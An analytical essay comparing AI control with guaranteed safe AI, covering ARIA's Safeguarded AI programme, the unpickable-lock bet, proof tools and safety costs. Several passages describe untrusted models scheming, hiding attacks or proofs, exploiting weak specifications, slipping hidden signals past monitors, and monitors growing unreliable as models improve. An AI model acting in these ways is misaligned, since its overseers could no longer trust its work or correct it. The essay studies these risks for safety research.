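In 2025, Ammann published a long reply to the critics. Her main argument about world models is that they don't have to be exact, because a sound overapproximation is enough. Hatfield-Dodds answered that it is "risible" to claim that such models are feasible if they also have to be non-vacuous, meaning that they rule out enough to be useful. A model in which anything can happen is sound, but a gatekeeper using it has to refuse every proposal.

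A small example of Omohundro's shows how a sound model becomes vacuous. Suppose x is somewhere between 0 and 1, and a verifier wants to bound x − x. The answer is always 0. But the simplest method, interval arithmetic, keeps track only of the range of each quantity and forgets that the two are the same. It takes the smallest value minus the largest, and the largest minus the smallest:

x − x lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1

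This is true, since 0 lies in that range, but the range is twice as wide as the one for x. If the verifier subtracts the result from itself, the range doubles again. After 20 steps it is more than a million wide, although the true answer is still 0.

Verifiers can get tighter bounds by splitting the range of x into ten equal pieces and treating each one separately, which puts the first answer between −0.1 and 0.1. But with ten quantities that influence one another, ten pieces each would make 10¹⁰ combinations to check. Omohundro points to cleverer methods of tracking how quantities depend on each other, and expects advanced AI provers to find accurate bounds. Another commenter replied that tracking every such dependence takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the system, and that these bounds already become extremely wide for tiny neural networks on toy tasks. Omohundro partly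 agreed. He doubts that bounding a large language model's behaviour is fruitful, and would instead have the model write a simple program or control policy that comes with its own proof.

Ammann offers a more encouraging example, a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The hardest thing to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. The engineers represented it with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most people. This shows that a crude model can capture what matters for a task. But as Ammann says, nobody has certified how wrong the springs can be, so the robot isn't evidence that such a model can be sound.

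She also argues that guarantees over short periods would help a lot, especially with a backup controller ready to take over. This works for harm that shows up quickly and the backup can undo, such as a power line starting to overload. It doesn't help much with an error in research that people rely on a year later, because there is no moment when a backup could have taken over.

Her third reply is that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions that might be false, and that with guaranteed safe AI they are at least written down where people can audit them. This is an advantage over a test whose assumptions nobody has stated. The advantage is greatest for assumptions the modellers know they are making, but the dangerous ones may be those nobody thought of. Skalse has said that practical systems would probably have to include some uninterpretable components to stay competitive, at least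 in some domains. If the world model contains any of these, people could not audit all of its assumptions.

Hatfield-Dodds likes the plan to monitor running systems for signs that the world model is wrong, but says monitoring would be pointless if anyone really believed they had a guarantee. That conclusion is hasty, because the guarantee depends on the world model being right, and a monitor can check for that. The objection is fairer as a complaint about the name. One researcher who works on guaranteed safe AI described it as providing some layers of Swiss cheese, each with its own holes, and added that if people agree with this description, "guaranteed safe" is a misnomer.

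### Which tasks fit

Ammann thinks the approach is best suited to domains that scientists understand well and that aren't dominated by chaotic behaviour, such as electrical grids, supply chains and the management of research and development. She considers it a poor fit where the result depends on what individual people do, unless their actions average out, as they do in a whole city's electricity demand. She also doesn't see it as a promising way to make chatbots safe, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify formally what a safe answer is.

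Driverless cars, one of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples, fall on both sides of this boundary. The car's brakes are easy to model, but an individual pedestrian is not. Suppose that a person on the kerb could be in the car's path within one second, and that the car takes half a second to react and then loses 7 metres per second of speed every second. To be certain of stopping in time, the car could pass at no more than 3.5 metres per second, or about 13 km/h. A world model in which people on the kerb usually stay there would let it drive faster, but the guarantee would then depend on a forecast about one person.

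davidad, in *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, the forum page of David Dalrymple, goes further than Ammann on chatbots. He says that highly capable general-purpose chatbots wouldn't be safe without ambitious value alignment, which is the problem that guaranteed safe AI was meant to avoid. He doesn't think people need direct access to such systems, since the economy could grow enormously with AI that only works towards specifications people have agreed on. Joe Collman replied that this seems to mean a malicious superintelligence could manipulate people's minds only indirectly, which isn't the level of assurance he wants from something called guaranteed safe.

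The restriction matters because the approach targets AI that, according to Ammann, may be able to exploit human psychology. A critic asked her how anyone would write a sound overapproximation of human psychology. The critic also asked how much economically valuable work would remain if such AI were used only for tasks with formally checkable solutions. Nobody in the discussion gave an estimate, though Ammann argues that many narrow applications could together cover a wide range of tasks, because developers could use the same workflow to produce each one.

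Hatfield-Dodds is frustrated that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains when discussing whether the approach is feasible, but the need for rigorous guarantees on powerful general AI when discussing why it is important. He grants that different people are often making the two arguments. But a guarantee for an electricity grid only makes one possible target harder to attack. It doesn't otherwise reduce the danger from a model that is also writing software, advising managers and doing research elsewhere in the same company.

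Dalrymple may since have changed his priorities. According to the summary of an interview in Web Directions' *Alignment with Awakening*, he describes a shift away from formal verification towards coalitions of aligned AIs, because he no longer thinks global coordination on safe AI use is plausible. This objection differs from Dickson's and Hatfield-Dodds's, and it doesn't suggest that he now agrees with them about world models.

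### The bet on an unpickable lock

*Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) listed 14 projects that could advance the approach. One was a mechanical lock that provably can't be picked. Designers would model the lock and the ways of picking it, and prove that none of those ways opens it. A lock is small and obeys well-understood mechanics, but it has to withstand an intelligent opponent. Hatfield-Dodds called the lock project "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and offered to bet that nobody would attempt it, or that the attempt would fail.

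Omohundro declined, saying that he thought these projects should happen but wasn't predicting that they would. Someone who appears to be Goldhaber accepted, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000. Ignoring draws, Hatfield-Dodds expects to profit at those odds only if he is more than about 91% confident of winning.

Hatfield-Dodds wins the bet at the end of 2026 unless there is a formally verified design for a mechanical lock, the proof shows that the lock can't be mechanically picked, and someone has made at least three consistent copies. The design must allow at least a thousand different keys and be unpickable with each. If the locks exist by then, experts who have been able to study the design in advance have until the end of 2027 to try to pick them, perhaps in an open challenge at the hacking conference Defcon. Hatfield-Dodds wins if an expert succeeds, and the other side wins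 if credible attempts all fail. If nobody makes a credible attempt, or it is unclear whether anyone produced the locks, each side gives half its stake to charity.

One commenter on the negotiations suggested that the two parties first define what counts as picking a lock. Another objected that defining it was a large part of what the bet was about, since any specification will have holes that its writers didn't foresee. The parties agreed that a moderator of the LessWrong forum, backed by a vote of the team that runs it, would resolve any disputes. A machine can check a proof that nobody can pick the lock under the proof's definition of picking, but people will have to decide whether that definition was reasonable.

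By early October 2026, nobody appears to have announced a formally verified design, let alone made three locks from one, so Hatfield-Dodds is likely to win at the end of December. The closest thing to a demonstration is an unverified lock by the engineer Shane Wighton, who runs the channel Works By Design. Vedhathiri (2026), in *The Unpickable Lock*, explained in April that turning the key moves the whole mechanism out of reach of tools. Omohundro had suggested something similar, a lock that physically separates the part that reads the key from the part that checks it. Hackaday's *Defeating The [Works By Design]’s Unpickable Lock* (2026) followed less than two weeks later. Wighton's lock doesn't count towards the bet, because nobody appears to have tried to prove anything about it, but it shows that a persuasive design is worth little without a proof or a long record of failed attacks.

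A proof might not have protected the lock either. One commenter on Hackaday's article argued that anything that operates a lock must change something inside it that a sensitive enough instrument could detect from outside. Another replied that unpickable locks exist if you limit the effort allowed for picking them. A formal specification would have to state that limit, and an attacker would then look for a method that took slightly more effort.

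In early 2025, Hatfield-Dodds called guaranteed safe AI vaporware and said he would love to see a demonstration project and perhaps lose his bet. A defender thought this was unfair because the main paper was less than a year old and several groups had only just received funding. That defence was reasonable then, but the paper is now nearly two and a half years old. But if Hatfield-Dodds wins in December because nobody tried to build the lock, that will be only weak evidence that it can't be done. It would be much stronger evidence if somebody verified and built a lock and an expert then picked it.

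## Which approach can be ready in time?

A safeguard is of little use if it arrives after the model it was meant for. Both groups expected AI to do much of the work, but they differed on what had to happen before a developer could start.

### What each side expected in 2024

Redwood Research thought that companies could start using AI control at once, since its plan needed no fundamental breakthrough. It claimed that control would be more tractable than alignment until about 2032, but this claim did not cover formal proof. Companies, in its plan, would run a control evaluation, find out what gets through their safeguards, fix the safeguards and run the evaluation again, using the actual model and the tasks they planned to give it. Each stronger model needs a new evaluation, so a company never finishes this work.

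Redwood's timetable also depends on the leading companies holding back before their models become uncontrollable. Redwood hopes that political support could make a delay of at least a few years possible. Controlled models might extend the delay by measuring risks in ways that outsiders can follow, helping to enforce government rules and designing better ways to track computing power. Companies could then put off building wildly superintelligent AI for decades. All of this requires companies and governments to cooperate, but it doesn't require a technical breakthrough.

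Dalrymple and colleagues gave no date for guaranteed safe AI as a whole. They thought a concerted effort could bring significant progress on the core problems, and that AI would make specifications and proofs easier to write. They came closest to a forecast for one component, an automated system for mathematical reasoning, which they said "may be realizable in the coming years". They also expected some narrow successes, such as remote kill switches and verified sensors, even if the most ambitious plans failed. They wanted a portfolio of research partly because nobody knew when dangerous models would arrive.

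They described how developers might build the reasoning system. Language models would first collect the literature in mathematics and computer science. One model would translate a theorem from ordinary language into a formal one, a second would look for a proof, and a conventional program would check the result. A successful proof doesn't show that the translation was right, because the translator may have produced a different theorem that happens to be true. The developers would therefore check whether the formal theorem helps to prove other results, as the original does. If so, they would use the translation to train the translator, while the second model would learn from its own successful proofs.

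The authors thought such a system would be fairly safe to build because it would study only mathematics and computer science, and could only add proven facts to a library. It would know little about the outside world and have no practice dealing with people. Developers could then use this narrow AI mathematician, which would have little opportunity to seek power, to check a much more dangerous model.

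### How ARIA's plan changed

The British agency ARIA has put these expectations to a practical test. ARIA (2024) published the first version of its Safeguarded AI thesis in February, and the programme began in the middle of that year. The agency wanted a scalable proof of concept in one domain by the end of the programme, and The Next Web (2024) mentioned electricity grids and supply chains as candidates. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) centred the plan on a gatekeeper that is itself built with advanced AI.

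ARIA dropped the machine-learning part of the plan first. It had intended to give one organisation an £18m grant to develop AI that could use the programme's mathematical tools, with applications due by 1 October 2025, and had already paid a handful of teams to prepare full proposals. Shortly before the deadline, Dalrymple, then the programme's director, told colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants. The agency's chief technology officer asked whether they could simply stop, and the chief executive agreed.

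Dalrymple gave his reasons that November in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and METR's measurements were consistent with this. He now expected many of the abilities the grant was supposed to develop to appear soon without it. He thought ARIA would do more good by improving the tools those models could use.

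ARIA later changed the programme's intended applications as well. It had wanted to show that developers could offer AI for particular physical tasks with quantitative guarantees, at much less risk than offering a general-purpose chatbot. According to ARIA's programme page, this plan relied on the possibility that high-risk AI would not become openly available, which rapid progress had ruled out. The agency cancelled its next call for projects on physical systems and turned mainly to cybersecurity, but let the projects it had already funded run to their planned end.

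| Part of the programme | Original plan | Plan since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Write world models and specifications, and check proofs, mainly for AI that controls physical systems | The same, but also for software, computer hardware and scientific models |
| Machine learning | Develop AI that can use the tools | Cancelled, because general frontier models should be able to do it |
| Applications | Gatekeepers for areas such as electricity grids, supply chains and clinical trials | Verified security software first, with physical systems to follow as the tools improve |

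Between the November interview and May 2026, Dalrymple became the programme's technical advisor and Nora Ammann, who had helped to run it since before it began, succeeded him as director. In her new thesis, Ammann puts the programme's end at the close of 2027. The programme's aims are broad, but she defines success by then more modestly, as a usable set of tools and some credible demonstrations on systems that matter. She expects other people to produce the most important applications afterwards.

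The change confirms the 2024 assumption that AI would become useful for formal work, which happened sooner than the programme's director had expected. But it undermines his and his co-authors' assumption that developers could get this help from a narrow system with little knowledge of the world. ARIA now expects to get it from general-purpose frontier models, which have a great deal of that knowledge and may be untrusted. This doesn't make the proofs less reliable, but the models may also help people write the specifications, which a proof checker can't verify.

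### What the programme is building

Ammann's thesis argues that existing proof software suits people working at human speed, and that large groups of AI agents need something different. The planned system would work like a shared database that accepts a theorem only with a valid proof. Each agent would have its own copy and could explore a different line of argument without waiting for the others. The database would also keep failed attempts, so people could later see how a result was reached. When two agents' changes conflicted, it would identify the requirement they had broken, whereas ordinary file-merging software only shows which lines differ.

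For systems such as a power grid run by a neural network, a conventional proof may not be feasible. The programme hopes to use certificates that are hard to find but much easier to check. One kind assigns a number to every state of the grid, and the number falls at each step until the grid is stable. An AI can search for a suitable assignment for as long as necessary. The checker only has to confirm that the number always falls, regardless of how the AI found the assignment.

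The tools also need a common mathematical language for things as different as computer programs, random events, physical movement and neural networks. Ammann compares this goal to the relational model of 1970, which is still the basis of most database software. This is basic research, and it is hard to predict when it will produce results. In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed several of the theory projects as closed, including one on the core representation, and others as active. One of the active projects, at Oxford, is on how to certify AI agents.

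The choice of cybersecurity makes success by 2027 more likely, because programmers can test a change to software in minutes, while a change to an electricity grid takes much longer to try out. HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, also provides a precedent. Its formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by red teams on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive. HACMS didn't solve the problem that proofs take far more effort as systems get larger, and ARIA hopes AI will help with this.

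In November 2025, Dalrymple's favourite candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to secure connections between two points over the internet. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to have dedicated wires for such connections, but many now use the internet, where attackers can reach them. A working firewall would be valuable and would fairly test whether AI has made verified software cheaper, but not whether anyone can write a world model good enough to let a powerful AI run the grid itself.

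### Results so far

ARIA doesn't appear to have announced a working AI system in any physical domain that runs under the kind of guarantee the first thesis described. A team from the start-up HASH has done useful preparation in biopharmaceutical supply chains. It has interviewed more than 80 people who work in them, built mathematical models of the processes and identified promising uses for AI, and it is now working with industrial partners.

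ARIA (2026) opened its first call for cybersecurity projects in May. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* described a plan for three to six teams to build verified software and one central red team to attack it. The agency has since funded eight projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices, but it hasn't published results. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and ARIA's funding page says the red team will test every verified system. The proofs should rule out the failures they cover, so a successful attack would show the teams what their assumptions had missed.

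A second round opened on 4 September 2026, and applicants will hear the outcome on 30 November, according to Innovate UK Business Connect. A team that started the next day would have time for only about seven cycles before the end of 2027. That may be enough to verify an important component, but it leaves very little time for the physical systems that Ammann wants to take on once the tools are better. She is still considering whether to open another call for applications in 2027.

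### How far AI can prove a given statement

Around the time Dalrymple and colleagues wrote their paper, a common measure of AI's ability to write formal proofs was miniF2F, a collection of competition mathematics problems stated in formal languages. The best-known systems had gone from solving 26% of the problems to 63%. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (April 2025), Ren and colleagues reported 88.9%, so the collection now leaves little room to measure progress.

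At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems with proofs in Lean, a programming language whose checker verifies each step. It took up to three days on a problem, far longer than the contestants had. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, so its success is little evidence that an AI can decide what needs to be proved.

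Current systems have moved on to research mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warns that results without one could contain errors. The number of manuscripts suggests that producing proofs is no longer the main obstacle for many well-defined mathematical statements. It isn't a success rate, though, because it excludes the problems on which the model failed.

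Language models have improved similarly at writing verified software, though the best figures are about a year old. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, including Tegmark, asked general-purpose models to write programs and prove that the programs met formal specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language that finds much of the proof automatically, but on only 44% in a verifiable form of Rust and 27% in Lean. On an older set of Dafny tasks, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. Today's models would probably score higher, but success on short, separate tasks doesn't show that a model could verify an operating system, whose parts depend on one another.

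Meanwhile, AI has been getting better at writing software without proofs. Ammann's thesis cites an experiment by the research organisation Epoch AI in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a set of bioinformatics programs with 16,000 lines of code. Epoch estimated that the work would take human engineers two to 17 weeks. Proofs have become much easier to produce, but much more code now needs them, and Ammann thinks that verification has so far fallen further behind.

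Dalrymple hopes that AI companies will use ARIA's free tools to train their models, which would narrow the gap. A model can learn to pass ordinary tests without solving the problem, but cheating a proof checker is much harder. If the models get better at writing proofs, the tools become more useful. But this training rewards a model only for meeting the specification it is given, so the model could still learn to exploit a weak one.

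### How far AI can choose the right statement

Suppose engineers want a firewall to accept only messages from a certain power station. They specify that every message must carry a valid digital signature. An AI writes the program and proves that it complies. An attacker records a genuine command to open a circuit breaker and sends it again the next day. The firewall lets the command through because the signature is still valid. The proof is still correct, but the specification should also have required each message to be new.

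AI can help find such mistakes. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that it could propose specifications, criticise them and look for cases where two candidates give different answers. If the engineers were comparing the rule about signatures with one that also required each message to be new, the AI could show them the repeated command, and they would see which rule they wanted. Ammann's programme includes work on such methods, and on drawing out requirements that people know from experience but have never written down.

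This help is most reliable when the engineers can judge each example themselves. They can understand a repeated message, but they may not know whether an unusual flow of power would damage a transformer. An AI could run simulations for them, but the simulations would come from another world model that somebody has to check. An untrusted model could show the engineers a hundred harmless differences between the candidate rules and leave out the dangerous one. The engineers could use several models and search for differences with conventional software, but neither method would find a danger missing from all the candidates.

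Suppose that verifying a component takes ten months, with eight spent on proofs and two on the specification and its assumptions. If AI makes the proofs a hundred times faster, the whole job takes just over two months. That is nearly five times as fast, but speeding up the proofs further would save at most another two or three days. For an electricity grid, where the world model is likely to take up most of the time, faster proofs would help much less.

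The progress in mathematics supports only part of the hope behind guaranteed safe AI. Mathematicians mostly agree on what their terms mean, and changes in the physical world can't make a theorem false. Ammann distinguishes between the scope of formal methods, the range of things they can describe, and their scale, how close the verified results come to real use. Better provers mainly increase the scale. To increase the scope, researchers still have to find good descriptions of physical and social systems, and a prover's success rate on a set of theorems doesn't show how soon they will.

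### What faster progress does to control

METR's time horizon gives some idea of how quickly the models are changing. It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 at 214 minutes, and found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The UK's AI Security Institute has since estimated a doubling time of about four months, using an 80% success rate. METR now puts Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long.

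Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, has risen more steadily, by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Neither measure predicts when a model will be able to defeat a company's safeguards, but they suggest that researchers probably won't have many years to prepare.

This growth matters for control because it widens the gap between the untrusted model and whoever or whatever checks it. If GPT-4, Redwood's example of a trusted model, were still the monitor, it would now be overseeing models with a time horizon more than 270 times as long as its own. A monitor doesn't need to be as capable as the model it watches, because noticing a suspicious action can be easier than planning one, but the gap can't keep growing without eventually making the monitor unreliable.

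Suppose a company trusts models with a time horizon of up to 30 minutes, and its safeguards work until the untrusted model reaches 16 hours. Going from 30 minutes to 16 hours takes five doublings. At one doubling every seven months, roughly the average from 2019 to 2025, the company would have almost three years before the gap became too wide. At the four-month rate it would have 20 months, and at METR's 89 days only about 15. These limits are invented, and a time horizon doesn't measure how well a model can deceive a monitor. But the example shows that faster doubling can greatly shorten the time a company's safeguards remain useful, even if the safeguards themselves don't get worse.

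The company could recover some of that time by finding good reasons to trust a stronger model. If it could trust models with a horizon of two hours, it would gain two doublings, or eight months if horizons double every four months. But it is harder to argue that a stronger model is too weak to scheme, so the company would eventually need evidence about the model's aims.

Faster progress also leaves less time for each evaluation. If the time horizon of the best models doubles every four months, it grows by about 68% in the three months that the red team might need to look for attacks. The company may therefore have a stronger model ready before it has finished testing the last one. AI helpers can speed up the search, but untrusted ones may withhold attacks they find, and trusted ones also fall behind the best models.

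Human review limits both approaches. With AI control, if agents make 10,000 changes to a company's software in a week and people review the most suspicious 1%, they have 100 changes to read. If the agents become ten times as productive, the reviewers have 1,000. With guaranteed safe AI, if all the changes have to meet the same specification, people can review it once and let a checker examine the changes. This advantage disappears if every task needs its own specification, as much research and business advice would.

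A proof also stays useful longer than a control evaluation. A program that provably rejects unsigned messages will reject them no matter how intelligent the sender is. If a stronger attacker gets around the proof's assumptions, for instance by stealing the key, the engineers have to extend those assumptions, but they don't have to start again whenever somebody releases a better model.

### Ready for what?

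Control has reached companies faster than guaranteed safe AI. Google DeepMind was using a prototype monitor within about two and a half years of Redwood's first control paper. The July incident at OpenAI suggests that the problem is partly that companies don't use control carefully enough, which they could fix without waiting for research. It is much less certain that they can keep evaluations good enough for the next few generations of models.

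Guaranteed safe AI could plausibly produce important pieces of verified software by the end of 2027. It seems very unlikely to produce a general gatekeeper for powerful AI by then, and ARIA is no longer trying to build one on that schedule. If dangerous models are only a year or two away, developers will have to rely mainly on control for most tasks. With ten years, researchers would have time to extend proofs well beyond software, though they may still not find adequate descriptions of people or markets.

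The faster schedule for proofs also assumes that frontier models will cooperate. Ammann lists as an open question whether her programme should expect them to remain reasonably steerable through 2030. She designed the work so that nobody has to trust the AI agents blindly, but she accepts that how much they can contribute depends on how aligned and reliable they are. A model that secretly withheld its best proofs wouldn't make the finished software unsafe, but it could delay the software past the time when people needed it.

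## What does each approach cost in usefulness?

A safeguard can be ready in time and still go unused because its safety tax, the money, speed or usefulness lost by using it, is too high. Competition makes this more likely. Suppose two companies sell AI agents for programming, and one adds checks that make its agents 20% more expensive. Customers who can't see the difference in safety will switch to the less careful company, which then has more to spend on its next model and may build the most powerful AI.

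How often a developer has to apply a safety measure also matters. If every action requires it, the total burden grows with use. If every new model requires it, the burden grows with the pace of releases. If the developer has to do the work only once, the burden per model falls for as long as the result stays useful.

| When the developer pays | AI control | Guaranteed safe AI |
|---|---|---|
| For every action | Monitoring, human review, and delays to harmless work | Finding and checking a proof, and refusing harmless actions that can't be proved safe |
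| For every new model | A new control evaluation | Little if a gatekeeper checks each output, more if the verifier has to certify the whole system |
| Once, with updates | Monitoring software and review procedures | Proof tools, and a world model and specification for each use |

Suppose that testing costs £2m for each new model. A specification and proof tools would cost £20m, after which checking each new model would cost £200,000. Proof would become cheaper overall at the twelfth model, which a company releasing four models a year would reach in three years, provided the models are still doing the job that the specification describes. These figures are invented, but they show why a company worried about next year might choose testing even if it costs more in the long run.

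### What control takes away

Much of the cost of control comes from having a monitor screen each action and people review the suspicious ones. Suppose an average action costs 10p, the monitor adds 0.5p, and people review one action in 1,000 at £5 each. Review then adds another 0.5p per action, so the safeguards add 10% to the cost. If a stronger agent's work is harder to judge and the monitor has to refer one action in 50, review alone adds 10p per action, and the average action costs about twice what it would without safeguards.

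Other safeguards make the agent less useful. A developer can have a trusted model paraphrase the agent's messages to remove hidden signals, but the paraphrase may lose some detail. The developer can also give parts of a task to a weaker model, or keep its strongest model out of work that nobody can check. Because the developer tests the safeguards on the actual model and tasks, it can choose a different trade-off between safety and usefulness for each kind of work.

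Redwood reported in its first control paper that its techniques made a model much safer in a simple programming setting with little loss of performance. This evidence is encouraging but narrow, and it doesn't cover the effort involved. Redwood thinks a company would have to make control a core priority. Still, a company can add these safeguards to models it already has, even if its rivals don't.

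Redwood admits that control becomes too inefficient to be practical for sufficiently powerful models. In the example above, the company could hire more reviewers for a while, but eventually the reviewers wouldn't understand what they were reading. Redwood describes an AI that designs new proteins by a process nobody can follow, even with months of study. If those designs are much better than any that people can understand, a company may fall too far behind unless it accepts designs its reviewers can't check. Redwood thinks the most useful early work won't require this kind of AI.

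When a company can no longer control its next model, it can stay in control only by not building that model. The tax is then everything the model would have earned, plus whatever the company loses if a rival builds one anyway. Redwood thinks political support would be somewhat, but not much, harder to turn into such a delay than into money or computing power.

### What a proof costs

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that their methods are more expensive than evaluations and red-teaming. Their argument is that developers could reuse the expensive parts.

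The argument is strongest for a gatekeeper that checks outputs. If an electricity company replaces the AI that proposes settings for its grid, the physics of the grid stays the same, so the world model and the specification stay useful. If the company builds a new power station, engineers have to update both. A hospital would need a different world model and specification, but it could use the same proof checker.

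Verified software gives some idea of the labour involved. *seL4* (Klein et al., 2009) reports the time spent on the seL4 microkernel, which has about 8,700 lines of C. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and proving that the code met its specification took about 20. Nine of those 20 went into proof tools, libraries and other groundwork, and 11 into the proof for this kernel. The team expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take about six person-years.

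These figures support the claim about reuse, since the expected effort for a proof fell from 20 person-years to six. But six is still nearly three times the effort of designing and writing the code, and a competitor who skips the proof avoids all of it. At six person-years per 8,700 lines, a company that wrote a million lines a year would need about 690 people just for the proofs. Large connected systems would probably need more, because proof effort has historically scaled poorly with size, as Ammann notes in a 2026 thesis for ARIA.

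AI assistance has made proofs much easier to attempt, at least for short programs. If that extends to whole kernels, it could remove most of the extra work of verifying software like seL4, since the team spent only about four person-months writing the most abstract specification. It could also make it easier to repair a proof each time programmers change the code. But in ARIA's November 2025 interview, Dalrymple said only that AI may let people repeat the work of DARPA's HACMS programme faster and at lower cost.

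A cautious gatekeeper also makes a system less useful by refusing some actions that would have been safe, as the one for the water tank did. Better provers can find proofs for some of these actions, but not for those that are safe only because of facts missing from the world model. For example, a grid operator might have to pay for fuel every day to keep more power stations running in reserve, because the gatekeeper can't rule out a surge in demand that never comes.

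Dalrymple took this problem seriously in his original plan for ARIA. He wrote that a system's safety doesn't matter unless people will accept the system in place of less safe alternatives, and he wanted the programme's demonstration to beat existing operations on both performance and robustness. This may be achievable for a grid that runs on conventional software. But once other companies can offer an unrestricted AI for the same job, the safer system has to compete with that AI as well.

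### Can a restricted AI compete?

Hatfield-Dodds thinks verified tools can't replace generally capable AI, for two reasons. The first is that they are uncompetitive. He is happy for AI to write verified software and for people to use it wherever it works better, but he doesn't expect explicitly written programs to outperform machine learning at the tasks it does best. Somebody will still use a neural network for those tasks, and its risks will remain.

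His second reason is that a tool is easy to turn into an agent. A user can ask it which action would be best and have it write the answer as commands for a robot. A short program then carries out the commands, returns the results to the tool and prompts it again. A user can do this even if the company that released the tool never intended it to act. Hatfield-Dodds considers this trivial loop the only general difference between a tool and an agent.

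Omohundro replied that nobody has to give up machine learning, because a neural network can do any computation as long as a gatekeeper checks a proof of each solution. He argues that such an AI, which accepts only formal problems, could solve any problem people want solved as well as an AI that has its own goals and is free to act on them.

This answers part of the first objection. Hatfield-Dodds's point about explicit software applies directly to the plan in Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 paper, which would mostly keep neural networks out of deployment, but it applies less to a neural network that proposes settings for a grid through a gatekeeper. Omohundro's claim about any problem people want solved is far too strong. A company may want an AI to calm an angry customer, or to find out why a product isn't selling. Much of the work is finding out what the problem is, and no formal statement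 of it exists when the AI starts. An agent that can ask questions, look through records and try things has a large advantage there.

The two positions are closer on the second objection than they sound. Putting a gatekeeper inside the loop would give the user an agent that could take only approved actions. The danger comes from people who run the same model without the gatekeeper. Omohundro acknowledges this danger, so he wants computers, laboratories and other infrastructure to enforce the checks themselves. He said this would be simpler if powerful AI needed data centres costing a trillion dollars, because governments could regulate those. By early 2025, he was worried that models small enough to run on a phone might become powerful enough to do harm.

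If he is right about small models, a company can't protect the public just by restricting its own AI. The infrastructure has to withstand models from companies that accept no restrictions, and somebody has to pay to rebuild it. That cost doesn't make the careful company's product less useful, but that company has no special reason to pay it.

### What share of valuable work could it do?

A critic asked Ammann how much valuable work would be left for AI whose solutions people could formally verify, but nobody in the discussion gave a figure. In her 2026 thesis, Ammann looks for applications that could eventually be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year each, but she doesn't estimate what share of AI's total value they would make up.

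The original ARIA thesis comes closest to answering this question, though it was written before the question was raised. Dalrymple thought rival developers might agree not to use superhuman AI without quantitative guarantees, provided that the restricted systems offered more than 5% of unconstrained AI's potential value and the restrictions were needed for less than 15 years. He hoped that society would by then be well enough defended to use powerful AI freely.

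It may seem odd that anyone would settle for 5%. The reason is that his model treats the other 95% as mostly postponed. If restricted AI provides a share s of the full value for T years, and the full value is available afterwards, the share that a player keeps overall is

s × (1 − dᵀ) + dᵀ

where d is the discount factor, which makes later income count for less. Dalrymple used an interest rate of 5.33%, so d = 1/1.0533. With a share of 16.9% and a wait of ten years, a player keeps about 66% of the total value.

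Most of that comes from the second term. If restricted AI did no useful work for ten years, a player would still keep 59%. With a share of 5%, a player would keep 62% if the wait were ten years and 49% if it were 15. So shortening the wait by five years does more than raising the share from 5% to 20%, which would raise the 15-year figure only to 57%. The model can therefore make cooperation look attractive even if gatekeepers suit very few tasks, and it does little to answer the critic's question.

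The shares are also assumptions, which Dalrymple doesn't derive from a list of tasks. His chart gives 3% as the perception at the time and 20% as the reality after a successful programme, though an appendix uses 16.9% instead of 20%. Nobody seems to have responded to the critic by measuring the shares, and the results would keep changing as proofs became easier to produce and unrestricted AI became more useful.

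Control has no published fraction either. A developer can monitor almost any task, including ones with no formal specification, but can't know in advance how many tasks will still be worth doing with the delays and restrictions, or how many will produce work that the monitors can judge.

### Who has to agree?

Dalrymple's model also shows why he wanted agreement. In it, two players can each accept the restrictions or race ahead without them. If only one accepts them, that player very probably loses the race. When the wait is long and the restricted systems are worth little, both players would rather race. If those conditions improve, both would gain from mutual restraint, but each still does better by racing whatever the other does, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If the wait is short enough, restraint becomes each player's best choice as long as the other also holds back, which is a stag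 hunt.

A successful programme was meant to move the players into a stag hunt by changing their beliefs about the wait and the value. Even in a stag hunt, a player who doubts the other's restraint has a reason to race. The model also makes a generous assumption about what happens after cooperation, which is that a winner who used a safe design would share enough to leave the loser with at least 99% of what the winner got. Companies and governments may not expect each other to share that much.

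By May 2026, Ammann's thesis stated that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely, and the programme turned towards making society more resilient. This lowers the political requirement, because a bank can install a verified firewall, or a grid operator a verified controller, without waiting for an international agreement. Keeping powerful AI out of every use that lacks a guarantee is a much larger step and would need such an agreement.

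Control is easier to start because one company can begin alone, but it runs into a similar problem later. When models become too capable to control, the company has to hold back, while its rivals may not. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of more capable models, and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

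The change suggests that even a company that had publicly promised to pause can decide it would give up too much by doing so when others are close behind. This was one company's decision about pausing, not about everyday monitoring, which requires giving up far less. But it bears on Redwood's hope that leading companies will use a lead of one to three years to hold back. If the leaders are only months apart, each may have the same reason to continue.

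### Could proofs help rivals to agree?

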